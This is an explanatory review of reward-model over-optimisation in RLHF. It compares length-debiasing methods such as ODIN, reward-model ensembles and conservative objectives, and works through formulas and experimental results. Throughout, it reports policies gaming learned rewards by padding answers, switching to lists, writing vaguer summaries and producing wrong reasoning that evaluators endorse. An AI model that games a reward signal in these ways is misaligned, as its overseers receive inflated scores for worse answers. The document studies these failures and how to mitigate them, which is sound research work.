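# Removing spurious features from reward models: does it reduce over-optimisation, and how does it compare with ensembles and conservative objectives?

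## Reward models, over-optimisation and the three defences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use one when no program can check the answer, as with a summary or advice. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

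A reward model's score predicts which answer an annotator would pick, and developers use it as a proxy for answer quality. As a language model is optimised against the score, the score and the quality of its answers rise together at first. Eventually the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers have tried three broad defences: removing features such as length or formatting from the reward, combining several reward models, and restraining the optimisation itself.

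### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask annotators which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards.

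The step from choices to numbers usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one about 73%, a gap of three about 95%. The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Training adjusts it to minimise, on average over the comparisons,

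loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so the model can lower its loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the choice, whether or not the annotator cared about it.

The comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the optimal policy either. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because one spreads its scores more widely. Removing a feature from the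 reward may shrink or stretch the scores, which changes how strongly the policy is optimised. An experiment that does not control for this mixes the effect of rescaling the reward with the effect of removing the feature.

### Optimising against the reward

If the policy simply maximised the reward, it would collapse onto whichever responses score highest. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which optimisation starts:

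maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output.

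This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. These ratios are the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model. The scale of the rewards also matters, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

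Nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution by training the policy. The most common algorithm in the experiments on over-optimisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates to the policy. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same equation to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

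Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the policy at all. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest. Researchers usually compute its divergence from the reference policy as

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. The distance grows with the logarithm of n, so large increases in n produce small increases in distance. It is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

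This expression is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is close when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, so that the n samples almost never contain duplicates. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

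### The gold-model experiment

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with a learned reward. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality.

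Measuring the effect requires the true reward at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which in this set-up had only acted like early stopping.

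Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting policy's average score set to zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting policy's quality at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more gently, returning to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is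 infinite. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

PPO also needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported a similar result for summaries. At equal average reward, human judges rated best-of-n and PPO outputs about equally, though the PPO policy was further from its starting point. A divergence of ten nats therefore represents a different amount of optimisation for each method, so their results are not directly comparable at equal divergence.

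With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger reward models gave better results. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β shrank as the reward model grew, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score began to fall. More data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, they improved with every increase, provided the comparisons were new. Four passes over the same 2,000 pairs did not raise the gold score. A larger policy started with a higher gold score but gained less from optimisation, and its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

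One of the sampled questions, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates over-optimisation, though single questions are much noisier than the averages. With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34.

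Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly on noise, but half of every apparent gain is real, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that such noise cannot explain why the gold score falls rather than merely flattening. They expected most of the decline to come from responses outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the reward model may extrapolate this rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

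That experiment used models that are small and old by current standards, and it left open exactly how over-optimisation depends on the quantity of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They analysed a simplified problem in which the gold rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. In this problem, the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Divergence beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. By this analysis, a tenfold increase in comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

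To test the prediction, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, a curve in the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact exponent is less certain than the finding that the peaks grow slowly with M. The experiment reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy and did not train one by reinforcement learning.

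A gold model can stand in for the labelling process, showing what happens when a proxy learns from a known source of judgements and a policy then exploits the differences between the two. It cannot show where the labels differ from what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The riddle illustrates this, since at n = 30,000 the proxy selected an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The limitation is serious for spurious features, because a gold model that itself rewards length will count longer answers as improvements.

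Deterministic gold labels are also less noisy than human labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, so in some of their gold-model experiments they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons.

### Length as a spurious feature

A spurious feature predicts the labels without making the response better. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features of the response are fixed. This definition is relative to the audit distribution, the collection of responses on which researchers test the reward model, so a feature may be spurious on one collection and relevant on another.

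Length shows how awkward this can be. Of two answers that contain the same correct information, the longer is no better for being longer. But long answers often do contain more information, and then length carries real evidence of quality. Whether it counts as spurious depends on what else the researcher measures and holds fixed. The simplest kind of feature removal passes over the difficulty. It estimates by linear regression how much the reward rises with each unit of length, holding the other measured features constant, and subtracts that amount:

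new reward = old reward − g × length

where g is the estimated slope on the audit distribution.

The problem starts with a mild imbalance towards longer responses in the preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in three public datasets, and how strongly the scores of reward models trained on each dataset correlated with length.

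| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | votes on Stack Exchange answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | automatically generated | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. As a rough comparison, a rule that agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time has a correlation with them of only 0.11, and one that agrees 63.1% of the time has a correlation of 0.26. The figures in the last column are much larger, though they don't measure quite the same quantity. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, therefore describe reward models as amplifying a mild imbalance of 56–63% into a strong correlation. On WebGPT, the trained model was less than six percentage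 points more accurate than always picking the longer response, though a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does not reliably predict the policy it will produce.

Singhal and colleagues traced the amplification to how the reward model learned during training. On most pairs, its scores for the two responses stayed almost equal. It became confident mainly on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and its confident errors usually came from favouring the longer response. The model may therefore learn most of what it knows from a fairly small set of easy examples. A policy trained against it then learns to write longer responses. PPO against the WebGPT reward model raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

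Developers have since responded to this bias, in some cases too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured the padded answers. Several recent high-scoring models favoured the concise ones, and could rank a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to eliminate a preference for length. A removal method that can only lower the reward for length would make such models worse.

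Feature removal targets errors that a developer can name in advance, such as rewarding length, and is meant to leave the rest of the reward intact. Ensembles target errors on which reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues, for instance, trained several copies from different random seeds and combined their scores, so that a response overrated by only one copy gets a lower score than that copy alone would give it. Conservative objectives target errors on unfamiliar responses, whatever their cause, by penalising the policy for distance from known behaviour or for uncertainty about the reward.

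## Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several imperfect predictors works when they make different mistakes. In late 2023, two research groups tried this with reward models. A group at Cambridge and University College London concluded that ensembles, combined with cautious scoring rules, could practically eliminate over-optimisation. A group at Google found that ensembles reduced it, but that policies still exploited errors that all the members made.

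### Three scoring rules

Coste and colleagues, the first of these groups, trained five reward models on identical preference data. The random seed determined only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order in which each model saw the data. They then compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble with k members:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

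uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, R_k

The mean offers limited protection because one member that greatly overrates a response still pulls up the average. Worst-case scoring works as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it can be too cautious because a single score that is too low overrides accurate high scores from the others. Uncertainty weighting subtracts a penalty for disagreement between members from the average, and the developer sets the size of the penalty through λ.

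The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, using openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained the proxies on these labels, either unchanged or with a quarter of them flipped.

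The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to 30% higher than the single-model average when labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. The two conservative rules did not over-optimise, and the mean did so only with noisy labels. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero, so win rates are a clearer measure. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for uncertainty weighting. Most of the benefit under best-of-n therefore came from using several models rather than from the choice of rule.

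The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With noisy labels and the largest reward models, uncertainty weighting beat single models on 63% of prompts and beat the mean on 56%. With the smallest, the figures were 59% and 51%. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. When the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

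Disagreement among the members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised the mean, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some members overrated. With uncertainty weighting, the variance grew by about 20%. Validation loss would not have identified the vulnerable members in advance. In one set of five reward models, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were.

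The sample answers show a similar pattern. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub for many airlines. The policy trained with uncertainty weighting gave a shorter, less repetitive answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

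This design had the usual limits of a gold model. It was also limited by flipping labels at random, which favoured no particular feature, whereas reward models trained on human comparisons can all learn the same preference for length.

### Models that agree only on familiar text

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and first measured how much similarly trained reward models differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies at each size differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

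In the first of three tasks, TL;DR, the policy summarised Reddit posts. In the second, Helpfulness, it wrote an assistant's next reply in a conversation. Both used human comparisons. In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward came from models trained to predict whether one text follows from another, which tested the summaries' factual consistency.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them selected the responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models from other copies gave them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when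 the scoring model had a different fine-tuning seed, and 24% when it had a different pretraining seed. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining.

This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data determine how a model behaves on similar data, but its behaviour on other data depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Reinforcement learning made the problem worse, since the reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's outputs as training went on.

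Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained copy, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different one. Pairwise comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each reward model's scores, so one model could score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others, and the minimum would then be that model's score. To put the members on a common scale before combining their scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

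The table gives best-of-n results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward | TL;DR, n = 64 | Helpfulness, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
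| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results. More conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR. Single models also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data. With this judge, the types of ensemble did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

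Reinforcement learning optimised the reward more strongly. On TL;DR, with 770-million-parameter reward models, the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger T5 evaluator's score for the policy fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with a fine-tuning ensemble that averaged its members' rewards. With a pretraining ensemble, it rose from 1.85 to 2.04. With 220-million-parameter reward models, the same change lowered all three scores, and the pretraining ensemble's fell from −0.34 to −0.82. Diversity in pretraining therefore delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models shares some of their errors.

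The researchers then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and described five:

- On Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
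- The longest passage that TL;DR summaries had in common with the original post also doubled, after a similarly slight preference in the data.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

In each case the members of the ensemble all rewarded the change, so they did not disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the data. A policy can move to a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. On XSum/NLI, where any policy could easily learn to write less, ensembles brought little improvement of any kind.

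### Why shared errors survive

A short calculation shows why no choice among these scoring rules would have prevented the exploits. Write member i's score for a response as

R_i = t + b + e_i

where t is the true reward, b is the bias that the members share on that response, and e_i is member i's individual error. The individual errors average zero over all the models that the training procedure could produce, so b is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many of them. The three rules then give:

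mean = t + b + average of the e_i

worst case = t + b + lowest e_i

uncertainty-weighted = t + b + average of the e_i − λ × variance of the e_i

If the individual errors are independent with standard deviation σ, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of that part of the error to 0.45σ. The lowest of five normally distributed errors is on average 1.16σ below zero, so worst-case scoring lowers the score more for responses on which the models disagree more. The variance does not depend on t or b, because adding the same number to every score does not change their spread. All three rules leave b in the combined score in full, as does any other rule, such as the median, under which adding a constant to every member's score adds that constant to the result.

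Suppose three reward models score three answers to a prompt. A is the best answer, B is padded and C is odd.

| | A (best) | B (padded) | C (odd) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | C, B, A |
| Model 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | B, A, C |
| Model 3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | B, A, C |
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.17 | B, C, A |
| Worst case | 1.90 | 2.90 | 0.50 | B, A, C |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.14 | B, A, C |

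Model 1 alone would select C. Averaging the models' scores avoids this but still ranks C above A. Worst-case scoring ranks C last, as does uncertainty weighting for any λ above about 0.04. All the ensemble rules rank B first, and no value of λ could change that, because the models disagree about A and B by the same amount.

If the true rewards of A and B are 2.0 and 1.5, then B's score includes a shared bias of 1.5 for its padding. Feature removal tries to subtract that bias, which would put A ahead of B. Feature removal and ensembles address different terms in the equation, so subtracting the bias would do nothing about C, which model 1 would still rank first if used alone.

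The size of the shared bias cannot be determined from the members' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by showing that moving any amount from t to b leaves every score and disagreement unchanged. Telling whether the members agree because they are right or because they share an error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

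Shared error also limits how much a larger ensemble can help. If the total errors of k equally noisy models have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real evaluators, four were worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, and the judge's own mistakes look like errors common to all four.

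Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. As more independently trained models are averaged in an ensemble, the true reward of the resulting policy converges to that of a policy optimised for t + b. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of models. The ensemble therefore recovers the policy that the true reward would have produced if b is zero, but converges to a biased policy otherwise.

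A program can directly check a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Afrin and Shihab had five automatic judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum score and an uncertainty penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable, although five judges beat a single judge by 2.8 percentage points, averaged across the five possible single judges. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

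That experiment selected outputs from a fixed policy, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on similar problems, with language models evaluating its solutions. Replacing a single evaluator with several made the reward smoother during training, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept increasing. The policy had found reasoning templates that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

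Some of the shared bias comes from the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of open language models. The differences persisted in reward models trained for the study, which controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, found that they also slightly favour text written by their own base model. If an ensemble mixes base models, its members don't all share the same biases from pretraining, so the scoring rules can reduce the resulting errors. The members still share biases in the preference data if they all learn from the same comparisons.

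### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their three rules as separate heuristics, with λ as a number to tune. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one expression. The paper replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. An ensemble approximates p by treating each member's score as equally likely.

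They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the result, which shifts weight towards low rewards. The expected reward under this choice, plus the adversary's cost, gives the effective reward on which the policy should train:

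effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For an ensemble, the expectation is the average of exp(−R_i/β) over the members. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly move and the effective reward equals the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the harshest member, which gives worst-case scoring. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly

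μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty weighting with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that ignores skewness and heavier tails.

In the example above, with β = 1, the exact formula gives 2.00 for A, 3.00 for B and 1.12 for C. The normal approximation gives 0.14 for C, which is below the lowest of its three scores. No reweighting of the three models could produce a value that low, and Hahami and colleagues point out that the approximation becomes too pessimistic in this way when β is small. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and estimates of skewness would be worse.

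The derivation uses one β for both the adversary's cost and the KL penalty on the policy, so λ is no longer tuned separately. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the two numbers need not be equal. The choice appears to matter a great deal. Coste and colleagues obtained their best PPO results for uncertainty weighting with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and reported win rates for λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for an ensemble whose variance does not match its real uncertainty. They ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether their λ would train a better policy than a tuned one.

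The paper also derives a Bayesian version, which treats high reward as something to infer and averages over the possible rewards. This reverses the signs inside the formula, so uncertainty raises the effective reward, to μ + σ²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed. Lowering the reward is therefore not required by uncertainty alone. It is a choice to guard against the worst case, which makes sense when policy optimisation exploits the reward model's mistakes.

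The general formula treats shared bias exactly as the older rules do. Substituting t + b + e_i for each score gives

effective reward = t + b − β log(average of exp(−e_i/β))

so b passes through unchanged for every value of β. Only a distribution p that already allowed for the bias would lower B's reward, and the spread of the ensemble's scores does not contain that information.

### Cost and cheaper variants

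An ensemble of k full reward models needs k times the memory and k evaluations of every response. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), an ensemble of ten reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma took up about 90 gigabytes of storage. Coste and colleagues found little improvement beyond four or five members, and considered the training to need relatively little compute because each member starts from an existing pretrained model. A pretraining ensemble lacks this saving because each member needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others would not have to repeat the pretraining.

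The usual way to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs is to share most of the network among its members. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) attached three scoring layers to a single language model and used the lowest score. It compared this with three separate reward models and with ordinary PPO, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary PPO over-optimised, while the shared network reached gold scores similar to the full ensemble's after one pass over the training data, compared with three for each separate model. However, the scoring layers all use the same internal features, so they share any errors in those features.

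An intermediate option gives each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen model. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaging for reward models, which combines several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. The result takes no more compute to run than a single reward model and is meant to be more reliable on unfamiliar responses. But as Hahami and colleagues note, it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalise. Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

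Developers may gain more from a better starting model than from a better way of measuring uncertainty. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared several common ways of measuring it, including ensembles of small scoring networks on top of one language model. The language model's size and initialisation affected the results most, and they concluded that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. They measured accuracy and calibration on preference data but did not train policies against the rewards. Starting every ensemble member from the same tuned model also gives them all whatever biases that model has learned.

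## Training a reward model to ignore length and other surface features

If every reward model in an ensemble has learned to favour longer responses, averaging their scores keeps that preference. Developers can instead try to stop a single reward model from learning it by adding a penalty to the usual comparison loss. The penalty applies to a statistical link between length or another surface feature and the model's score or internal representation. Methods differ in which link they penalise and in what the developer has to know beforehand.

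### Two heads, one of them thrown away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced an influential method of this kind in *ODIN* (2024). Their reward model is a language model with two linear output layers, or heads, instead of one. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

ranking = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r = r_Q + r_L

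length = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

overlap = |w_Q · w_L|

Here L is the number of tokens in the response, ρ is the Pearson correlation across the training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads.

The ranking term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the quality and length scores, so neither score has to predict the annotators' choices on its own. The length term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a perfect positive correlation with it. Because this term uses the absolute value of the quality score's correlation with length, it penalises favouring short answers as much as favouring long ones. The overlap term discourages the heads from using the same direction in their shared representation.

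The length head fits the part of the labels that length can predict. With only one head, the ranking term would increase the score's dependence on length while the length term reduced it. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy against r_Q alone.

A win rate is a poor test of this method, since judges may also prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues therefore trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's score from a GPT-4 judge against the average length of its answers, and compared methods by the best score reached at each length. They evaluated ordinary PPO the same way, including versions that clipped the reward or subtracted a length penalty. Tuning these baselines improved the trade-off between score and length, but the researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings, and many settings only exchanged reward for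 length. ODIN almost eliminated the reward's correlation with length and achieved a better trade-off than the tuned baselines.

A penalty with a fixed coefficient is less dependable. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every token. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4% for one starting model and rose from 55.7% to 56.5% for another.

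ODIN's length term can miss some ways the quality score depends on length, because a correlation of zero rules out only a linear relationship. For example, if responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens receive quality scores of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to write 200 tokens whatever the question.

### When people preferred the longer answer

ODIN removes the effect of length on reward in the same way for every prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argued that this is a mistake, because a request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a longer answer than a narrow factual question. They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Vicuna. They compared an ordinary model, ODIN, a model trained on length-balanced data, and their own adaptive method, ALBM.

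| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors where the shorter response was chosen | Errors where the longer response was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer response. Bu and colleagues call these queries "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs by the annotator's choice, not by the prompt. Any reward model that stops relying on length will do worse on these pairs and better on pairs where annotators chose the shorter response, even if the annotators didn't care about length. The fall in overall accuracy is more informative. ODIN's error rate rose by about 25 percentage points in the first group and fell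 by about the same amount in the second, but the first group was larger, since the figures imply that annotators chose the longer response in roughly 60% of pairs.

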